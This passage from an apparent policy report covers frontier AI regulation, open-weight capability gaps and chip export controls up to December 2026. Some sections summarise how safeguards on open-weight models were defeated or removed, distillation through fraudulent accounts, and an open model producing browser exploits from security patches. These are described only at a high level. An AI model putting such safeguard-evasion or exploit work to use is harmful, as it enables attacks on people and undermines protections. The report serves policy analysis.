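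*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer would pause and notify the others, who would stop related work until adequate precautions were in place. In a survey of 51 experts, 93% thought laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The scheme could rest on public pressure, an agreement between developers, a shared auditor or a legal requirement. Alaga and Schuett single out antitrust law as an obstacle, and it is most serious for the versions that rest on agreement.

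Governments can remove much of this obstacle. Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, which gives the companies some protection from antitrust suits. The government used that power for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. A law that imposed Amodei's waiting period on every frontier developer would be simpler, since the companies would not have to agree on anything. But an American exemption would not bind the European Commission, and neither an exemption nor an American law would slow down a developer in China.

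## Can one country regulate AI strictly without losing ground?

A law can require precautions that companies are afraid to take alone and may be legally barred from agreeing on. But it binds only those within one government's jurisdiction, and its wider effect depends on how companies and other governments react. Scholars of regulation have made two opposite predictions about these reactions.

### Race to the bottom, or Brussels effect?

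One prediction is a race to the bottom, in which companies move to wherever the rules are lightest and governments loosen their own rules to keep jobs and investment. Each government that does this gives its neighbours a reason to do the same, so the governments are in a prisoner's dilemma of their own.

The other prediction is the "Brussels effect", which the law professor Anu Bradford named in 2012. When a large market such as the European Union sets a strict rule, foreign companies obey it to keep their customers there. They then follow it everywhere if that costs less than offering two versions of a product. Some also lobby their own governments to adopt the rule, so that domestic rivals bear the same cost. Bradford expects this only where the market is large, the regulator is able and willing to enforce strict rules, the target of the rules can't move elsewhere to escape them, and the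 product is hard to vary by market.

These conditions favour some AI rules over others. A country's rule about which models may be sold there applies to a company wherever it is based, so moving its headquarters doesn't help. A rule about training is easier to escape, because a data centre can be built wherever there is power and a supply of chips. A developer that uses a model only to build its successor also needs no foreign customers. So the Brussels effect should be strong for rules about products, but weak for rules about dangers that arise before release.

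### The evidence from pollution and privacy

Economists have studied the same question for decades in environmental regulation. In the 1970s the US Clean Air Act imposed stricter rules on counties with dirty air. Michael Greenstone found in 2002 that over 15 years these counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the rest. Some of those jobs probably moved to other American counties, so the national loss was smaller. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor found in 2008 that the American industries whose pollution costs rose most also had the largest increases in net imports from Canada and Mexico. But Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed the research in 2017 and concluded that the harm to trade, jobs and investment was real but small compared with other trends, and fell mostly on energy-intensive industries.

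Strict environmental rules have also spread from one government to others. California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the federal government, more than a dozen states copied them, and carmakers designed cars to meet them. In 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked the federal permission for several of California's newer car rules, so even a successful standard can depend on approval from a higher level of government.

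The EU's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, had mixed results. Microsoft extended the law's main privacy rights to customers worldwide, but Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish terms of service to its American ones, which put them beyond the law's reach. The law was also costly for small developers. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that it drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones.

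Regulation in a market as large as Europe has led AI companies to change their products, but also to withhold them. When Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added privacy controls and returned within about a month. Meta responded to European rules in 2024 by withholding its new multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU. A developer that can do without European customers has less reason to comply.

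### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Every provider of such a model must document it, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk", which brings further duties. The provider must:

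- notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of knowing that it will
- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and intrusion.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a model off the European market.

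A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories. So for most of the leading American developers, European law turned voluntary promises into duties backed by fines. But the law covers models that companies offer in Europe, so it generally doesn't apply to a model that an American company uses only for its own research.

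Pressure to loosen the Act began almost at once. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, warned in a 2024 report on competitiveness that burdensome rules were holding back European technology companies. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay. The Commission had already said it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. In November 2025 it proposed wider cuts to digital rules, which it expected to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

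The resulting 2026 agreement mainly postponed the rules on "high-risk" uses. Rules for systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The agreement also allowed mid-sized companies some of the lighter paperwork that the Act already allowed small ones.

This looks like a race to the bottom, except that governments acted on the fear of falling behind when no wave of companies had left. They also acted because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. The negotiators kept the main duties for models above 10^25 FLOP, so the cuts mostly helped the many businesses that use AI rather than the few companies that build the most powerful models.

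The Act is also not a good explanation for Europe's weakness in AI. Draghi's report noted that about 70% of foundation models since 2017 had come from the United States, and most of that period came before the Act. The report also cited scarce venture capital, fragmented markets, and electricity prices two to three times as high as America's as causes.

### American states and the federal government

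California has more power over frontier AI than most countries because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have their headquarters there. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California AI bill, SB 1047, arguing that it would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that moving would achieve nothing because the bill covered anyone doing business in California. The governor vetoed SB 1047 but signed a milder bill, SB 53, a year later.

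SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold. The largest of them must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in danger, and the law protects whistleblowers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for companies large enough to face the full duties. The state can enforce the commitments in a company's framework, but the law leaves the company to choose them and lets it change them if it publishes its reasons. SB 53 doesn't allow the state to block a model.

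New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and shortens the usual reporting deadline to 72 hours. The legislature had passed a version that forbade releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. Illinois followed in 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, credits SB 53 with inspiring both laws, so a version of the Brussels effect has worked between American states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a wider consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. That is one of the cheapest duties to comply with, so the consensus is weak evidence that a more expensive rule would spread the same way.

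There is less agreement about whether publication is enough. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writes that Anthropic used to hold roughly that view but now wants rules like those for aircraft. His proposal would require outside testing of large models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

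Federal politicians have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws, which is called pre-emption. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most of these laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 to 1. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The next attempt was the Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its ban was narrower, covering state laws aimed at model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

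In July the same two representatives introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. According to PolicyRisk's summary, it would have stopped states from creating new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for developers. A co-sponsor praised it for setting uniform standards instead of fifty different ones, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte. Uniformity saves companies money, but it also removes the states' freedom to experiment, which produced SB 53. In September ARI (2026), a campaign group, joined other organizations in asking the Senate for binding federal standards that states could exceed. A Senate draft reported that month by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, would override state AI laws in exchange for letting the government stop dangerous models and imposing a duty of care on AI companies.

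### The bills before Congress in December 2026

By December the politics had changed, and none of the three main bills to regulate frontier models would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. A fourth bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence.

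| Bill | What it would require or forbid | What it needs from other countries |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent checks on advanced models, but no binding federal safety standards | Little, because it mainly produces information |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Little for releases in the United States, but it can't prevent foreign ones |
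| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Federal safety standards, government evaluators inside companies, liability for what models do, and limits on the pace of development if the regulator sets them | Little for testing, much for limits on pace |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No superintelligence or systems with listed "precursor" traits, and a pause in advanced AI development | Almost everything, unless rivals are unable to build it |

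Congress could pass any of these by itself. The last column concerns how much each would achieve if no other country followed.

Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the four. The July text (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Provisional orders would last about 45 days and final ones up to 90, with renewal possible.

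Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Hashim and colleagues observe that it would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law. The executive has already gone further than Congress. The Office of Rep. Lieu says that the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models because of their hacking abilities. The White House has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. A president can quickly impose or drop such measures, or apply them to companies he dislikes. A statute would be harder to reverse and could give companies a right of appeal.

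Of the bills that would still allow AI development, the SAFE AI Act would intervene in it the most. The regulator could require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. It is the only bipartisan bill of the group, with one Republican among its three sponsors. The sponsors describe it as "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Its emergency powers would take effect almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, those measures would start around the end of 2028, perhaps several generations of models later.

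The Sanders-Casar bill would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine *Reason* objected in November that the bill's definitions would criminalize today's AI. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That ban would affect fewer existing products, but because AI already writes much of the leading companies' code, officials would still have to decide when AI's help counts as self-improvement.

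None of these bills is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed. Democrats will then control Congress, and several have competing plans.

### China's rules

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. California's SB 53 doesn't require clearance before launch. All companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public must use lawfully obtained training data and prevent illegal output, including content that threatens the Communist Party's rule. The accompanying standard calls for companies to test their models on large banks of questions and sets minimum pass rates. Regulators had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. Since September 2025,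 companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

These are real burdens, and officials can refuse a launch. But the rules exempt research and services not open to the public, and they focus on what a chatbot may tell people. They do not limit training compute or the automation of AI research. An official framework published in 2025 discusses loss of control, but it is only guidance.

China has no general AI law. The government put one on its legislative plans in 2023 and 2024, then dropped it in 2025. On 3 November 2026 the country's economic planning agency announced that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news outlet ifeng. If "whole life cycle" includes training, Chinese law could for the first time cover the stage that worries American safety researchers most. The agency has not published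 a text that would show whether training is included.

### Would strict rules hand China the lead?

Opponents of strict rules argue that any money or time American companies spend on compliance helps China catch up. Supporters often reply that China regulates too. That reply counters the belief that Chinese companies are free to do as they like, but it doesn't answer the claim that a limit on American training would help China, because China has no such limit.

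Whether compliance is cheap depends on the company. The Commission estimated in 2021 that meeting the AI Act's requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, or about 4%, with up to €7,500 more for checking. Industry groups thought this too low, and the cost would matter to a small company with one product. Frontier developers have far larger budgets. Researchers led by Ben Cottier of Epoch AI projected in 2024 that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. If a company hired 100 people at $500,000 a year each to deal with regulators, it would spend $50 million a year, or 5% of the cost of a $1 billion run.

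The delay a rule causes matters more to a country's lead than the money it costs. Publishing a framework causes no delay. A month of testing before release costs a month of sales, but the developer can keep working on the next model. A limit on the growth of capabilities, however, directly reduces the lead. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, the rule cuts its progress to three-quarters of the normal speed, and China continues at full speed. China then gains a quarter of a month every month and catches up after two years. If the rule halves American progress, China catches up after one year. In practice it might take longer, because Chinese developers learn from American models through distillation and published research, so slowing American progress would also slow theirs. Much of the American lead also depends on better access to chips, which safety rules don't affect.

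Some supporters add that people are more willing to use AI they trust, so good regulation should speed up its adoption. Edelman, a public relations company, found in 2025 that 72% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. The gap is consistent with this argument but doesn't prove it, since Chinese respondents may have other reasons for optimism, and regulation there also restricts criticism. Trust is mostly a reason to regulate products such as medical software, and has little bearing on whether a company should be allowed to automate research internally with its newest model.

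So the claim about China is a weak objection to disclosure, audits and incident reports, and a fairly weak one to testing before release. It is a stronger objection to unilateral limits on development, though how strong depends on how long the limits last and how large the lead is.

### How far national law reaches

American companies make the most capable models, so a strict American law could slow frontier development without a treaty for as long as those companies kept their lead. A law that stopped an unsafe model from automating research at Anthropic or OpenAI would remove that particular danger even if China did nothing. The EU has less power over development and relies mainly on controlling access to its market. Smaller countries can do little more than screen products, investigate incidents and copy other countries' rules.

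Any country can also apply its tests to foreign services. The EU does something similar for carbon. Since January 2026, it has put a price on the emissions from making imported steel, cement and some other goods, so that foreign producers don't undercut European ones that pay for theirs. Testing imported AI the same way as domestic AI would protect domestic companies from laxer competitors in their home market, but not in other countries' markets.

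A border rule works badly for open-weight models. A government can forbid companies to host one, but individuals can still download it from abroad, and an attacker in another country can use it against anyone. A border rule also does nothing against a model that a foreign laboratory never sells. Governments could address these dangers only with the cooperation of the country where the developer works, or by denying the developer the chips and knowledge it needs.

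## Can the leading countries keep powerful AI from spreading?

A country that withholds chips and knowledge from its rivals mostly gains time, and how much depends on how fast AI abilities spread despite the restrictions. Researchers measure this spread by the capability gap, the number of months it takes a follower to match a given ability after the leading developers reach it. For misuse, the most important follower is the best open-weight model, because anyone can run it and its release can't be reversed.

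### Measuring the gap

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December 2026 the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, stood at 368. The leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, stood at 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model.

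Most other estimates of how far open models lag are longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has a general index. Two estimates cover only hacking ability. One is Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October 2026, and the other is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, separates tests with public questions from tests with private ones.

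| What the tests measure | Estimate | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 3 months |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Various abilities, public questions | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months |
| Various abilities, private questions | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months |
| Hacking, July 2026 | AISI | 4–7 months |
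| Hacking, October 2026 | Barry | 6–7 months |

Barry's estimate predates Kimi K3.1 Pro and is based on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The estimate also depends on the choice of test. A developer can train a model for a public test, or the answers can end up in its training data, and the longer lag on private questions suggests that this raises the scores of open-weight models more than those of closed ones. Two general indexes from the same firm can also rank models differently. On Artificial Analysis's other index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 at its launch, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. On the Progress Index, it ties with Fable 5.1. An estimate of three months could easily be wrong by a month or two.

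These figures all compare models that the public can use, and Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Suppose a company finishes a model in June and uses it internally until releasing it in September, and an open-weight model matches it in December. The published gap is three months, but the real gap is six. The difference grows when companies delay a release for safety, as Anthropic did in November. The published gap is the better guide to misuse, because most attackers can't use an unreleased model. But the real gap matters more for recursive self-improvement, because a company uses its best model before anyone outside has seen it.

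Open models have been close behind closed ones for some time. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, DeepSeek V3 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, was surprised that the closed models' lead had not grown, given how much more compute their makers have. He added in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar benchmark scores.

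### How abilities spread

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reproduce a given ability. The usual estimate, which Epoch AI derived from language models released up to 2023 and *Compute & Hardware* repeats, is that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, or grows about 2.8-fold a year. The data would also fit anything from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, and the rate may well be higher now that AI does much of the research. At 2.8-fold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training compute today would take about 3.5 × 10^25 in a year and 4.4 × 10^24 in three years. A model just large enough to fall under California's law today could therefore have an equally capable successor below even the European threshold in three years.

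Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown pointed out in 2023 that better algorithms also help the leaders, who can use the computing power they save to build stronger systems. So the gap between leader and follower can stay the same while smaller and smaller groups become able to develop any particular ability.

Algorithms alone also can't explain why the gap is so short. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A developer with roughly a seventh of the leader's compute would need almost two years to match the leader's present model through better algorithms alone. If its compute also grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which new capacity has been growing worldwide, it would still need about a year. The best Chinese models have taken three to seven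 months. The comparison is crude, because leading companies don't spend all their compute on training and Chinese companies rent some of theirs abroad, but the followers are evidently getting some other help.

Followers can catch up partly through distillation, which means training their model on a leading model's answers and, when visible, its reasoning. This gives them some of the benefit of expensive training for the price of a subscription. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, no more than a busy programmer might have in a few weeks, so individual accounts would have been hard to tell from those of real customers. Companies can hide their models' reasoning, check identities and look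 for patterns across accounts, but stricter checks also annoy honest customers.

Distillation mainly helps a follower catch up, since a student model learns from what its teacher already does. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed models could pull ahead by training continuously on feedback from their own users, which a rival can't copy by querying the model.

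Publishing a model's weights spreads its abilities at once. Developers do it to win users and reputation, and customers like running a model on their own machines, where no supplier can see their data or cut them off. But anyone who downloads the weights can remove any safeguards the model has. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, an earlier Zhipu model, refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

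Weights can also leak or be stolen. In 2023 Meta shared its first Llama model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted it online. Companies guard their best models far more closely today, but a determined state might still steal them. Spies may instead steal the knowledge of how to build models or chips. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI trade secrets while working with start-ups in China.

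Much of the relevant knowledge spreads legally when people change jobs. Liang Mong-song, once a senior researcher at TSMC, helped the Chinese chipmaker SMIC make more advanced chips after he joined it in 2017. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist. California, where most of the leading laboratories are, doesn't enforce contracts that forbid employees from joining a competitor. Enforcing them would slow the spread of ideas but also make it harder for the laboratories to hire each other's safety researchers.

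### What an open-weight developer can hold back

A company that publishes a model's weights can still decide what the model learns. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

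Filtering did so little because hacking is close to ordinary programming. A model that can find and repair a fault in a large program has most of the skill it needs to exploit one. The timing of the filter may also have mattered, because K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*) and presumably kept whatever K3 had already learned.

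Filtering training data looks more promising for biological weapons, which depend on specialized knowledge that few customers want. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text containing such knowledge from the training data of small language models. The models' other abilities barely declined, and the gap in their knowledge remained even after extensive retraining on the missing subject. The models could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it, so filtering would hinder a novice more than an expert.

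Moonshot seems to have lost little by its restraint, as K3.1 Pro still became the leading open-weight model. But what attackers can get depends on the least careful developer. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had come out weeks earlier, and simple techniques defeated its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but SaferAI's results for the earlier model are consistent with theirs.

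### The attacks of autumn 2026

Software companies often publish the code of a security fix before most users have installed it, and a skilled attacker can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this with the Firefox browser. The model produced working attacks on six versions, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. At about $1,000 per attack, a small criminal gang can now afford work that once took a rare specialist.

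Real attacks rose at about the same time. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked increase since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, or buying access to closed models from illicit resellers. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, so the daily rate had risen at least sevenfold. Many of the Japanese breaches are thought to involve AI, but nobody has published a count of those that did, or of those that involved an open-weight model.

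The British agency also found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. Lambert, long a supporter of open models, discussed "Black October", a nickname for that month's flood of serious vulnerabilities, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He took reports that emergency security teams were overstretched as a sign that the system was working. That may be right for companies that can afford such teams, but many hospitals and town councils can't afford them.

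### Withholding chips

Chips are the easiest input to withhold from an AI developer, because they are physical objects and few companies can make them. The supply depends not only on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML but also on SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feeds data to the processor.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but since the start of 2025 its policy has alternated between tightening and loosening. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, or to export the weights of closed models trained on more than 10^26 operations (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*). In April the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20,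 a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In May it said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and in July it allowed H20 sales again. In November, after President Trump met President Xi in South Korea, the United States suspended for a year a rule aimed at subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended new limits on its rare earth exports (Blank Rome, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*).

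In January 2026 the United States made it easier to export a much better chip, Nvidia's H200, to China and Macau. Officials had presumed they would refuse licences for such chips, but began to judge applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* says an exporter must show that American customers have enough supply, and may not send more than half the computing power it ships to customers in the United States. The rule in the Federal Register also requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment and the buyer to screen its remote users.

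Those conditions still allow large chip sales to China. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, China's own chipmakers could not match the computing power of three million H200s before 2028 or 2029.

### Closing the back doors

Smugglers weaken the controls further. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with 140,000 as their middle estimate. The range is wide because successful smugglers leave few records. They typically buy through shell companies in Southeast Asia, and no American official later checks whether the chips are still there. Devices that report a chip's location would help enforce the controls and could also help verify a treaty.

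Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without importing them, through data centres in other countries. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that sales to Chinese-owned subsidiaries need a licence wherever the subsidiary is, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Chinese companies could still rent computing power from a foreign owner.

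BIS (2026) says a rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing limits by renting computing power from data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or several other countries. Computing power counts as significant at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Data centres that operate as one are counted together. Nvidia's H100 rates a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Frontier training takes tens of thousands of chips, which is far above it.

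The rule has two weaknesses. It applies only if the supplier knows about the Chinese use, which gives suppliers a financial reason not to ask. A Chinese company could also spread its business over many data centres that each stay below the threshold. That would be awkward for training, where chips constantly exchange data, but quite practical for running a finished model. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, partly to catch diverted chips. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence.

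Early signs suggest that losing this access hurts developers. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

### Can China make its own chips?

In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 6 million. Huawei's newest chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300 and half that of the H100, which dates from 2022. Multiplying the number of chips by their performance, they put Huawei's total output of computing power at about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. They attribute much of this gap to the export controls, because without ASML's most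 advanced machines, Huawei's manufacturer SMIC can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC does. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

Memory is also a bottleneck. Epoch AI expects Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to grow quickly, which would cut Nvidia's advantage in usable memory from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China could supply, its output in 2028 would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that even if Huawei's production rose a hundredfold by 2027, it would still be less than half of Nvidia's. That is hard to reconcile with Somala and Bye's figures, which imply that a roughly thirteenfold rise would bring Huawei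 to half of Nvidia's 2026 output.

Satellite images show China's shortage of computing power. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied images of Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They counted and measured the cooling units on the roofs of four buildings and estimated that the buildings could handle the heat from 286 megawatts of electricity. They inferred from the dates when the buildings came into use and Huawei's sales at the time that about 113,000 Huawei chips were running there, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The true figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre, has about 14 times as much computing power. Only two of the other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye reviewed were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

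If Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate is right and most of the smuggled chips were about as good as an H100, smugglers brought more computing power into China in 2024 than Horinger has now. So leaks can matter a great deal to China even when they are small by American standards.

### Do the controls achieve what they are for?

The controls have clearly kept computing power from China, but it is less clear that they have kept powerful AI from it, since the best Chinese model is only about three months behind on general tests. Supporters of the controls can reply that China got this close largely through smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation, and that the answer is to close those loopholes. Moonshot's reported fears about the November rule support this argument.

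A shortage of computing power also limits more than the quality of a country's best model. A country with a tenth of the leader's computing power can perhaps train one model that nearly equals the best, but it can't run as many copies, serve as many customers or try as many experiments. If AI research increasingly depends on large numbers of AI agents, a shortage of chips should hurt China more than it has so far.

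Opponents argue that the controls push China to build a chip industry that Washington can't influence. By cutting Chinese companies off from Nvidia's products, the United States gave Huawei a huge captive market. The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes Huawei as leading Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency. In 2025, a Huawei executive claimed that domestic firms had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. The food-delivery company Meituan has since claimed that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's latest chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek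 opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*.

These claims show that Chinese chips can do the work, but not that China has enough of them. In September, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad. Beijing had been investing heavily in its chip industry since at least 2014, years before the controls, and was unlikely to have stopped if Nvidia's chips had stayed available. The controls probably sped up an existing policy.

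Whether the controls are worthwhile depends on when dangerous AI arrives. If it arrives before 2030, the controls will be effective in the years that matter most. If it takes until 2040, China may have its own supply chain by then, and the United States will have used up its leverage on the less dangerous models of the 2020s.

The controls also affect the chances of an agreement. By keeping China behind, they give it more reason to race, like the follower in the model by Roussel and colleagues. They also give Chinese officials a reason to see any American call for restraint as another attempt to hold their country back. But the United States could offer to relax the controls in return for limits on training. The bargain of November 2025 shows that both governments are willing to trade export restrictions, though that trade was over rare earths, and controls that Washington may give up for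 minerals are an unreliable basis for safety.

### Withholding the models

Governments can also try to control who uses a finished model. The Diffusion Rule's licence requirement for weights never came into real use, and the November 2026 rule formally removed it. But in June 2026 the US government acted more directly by restricting foreign nationals' access to Anthropic models.

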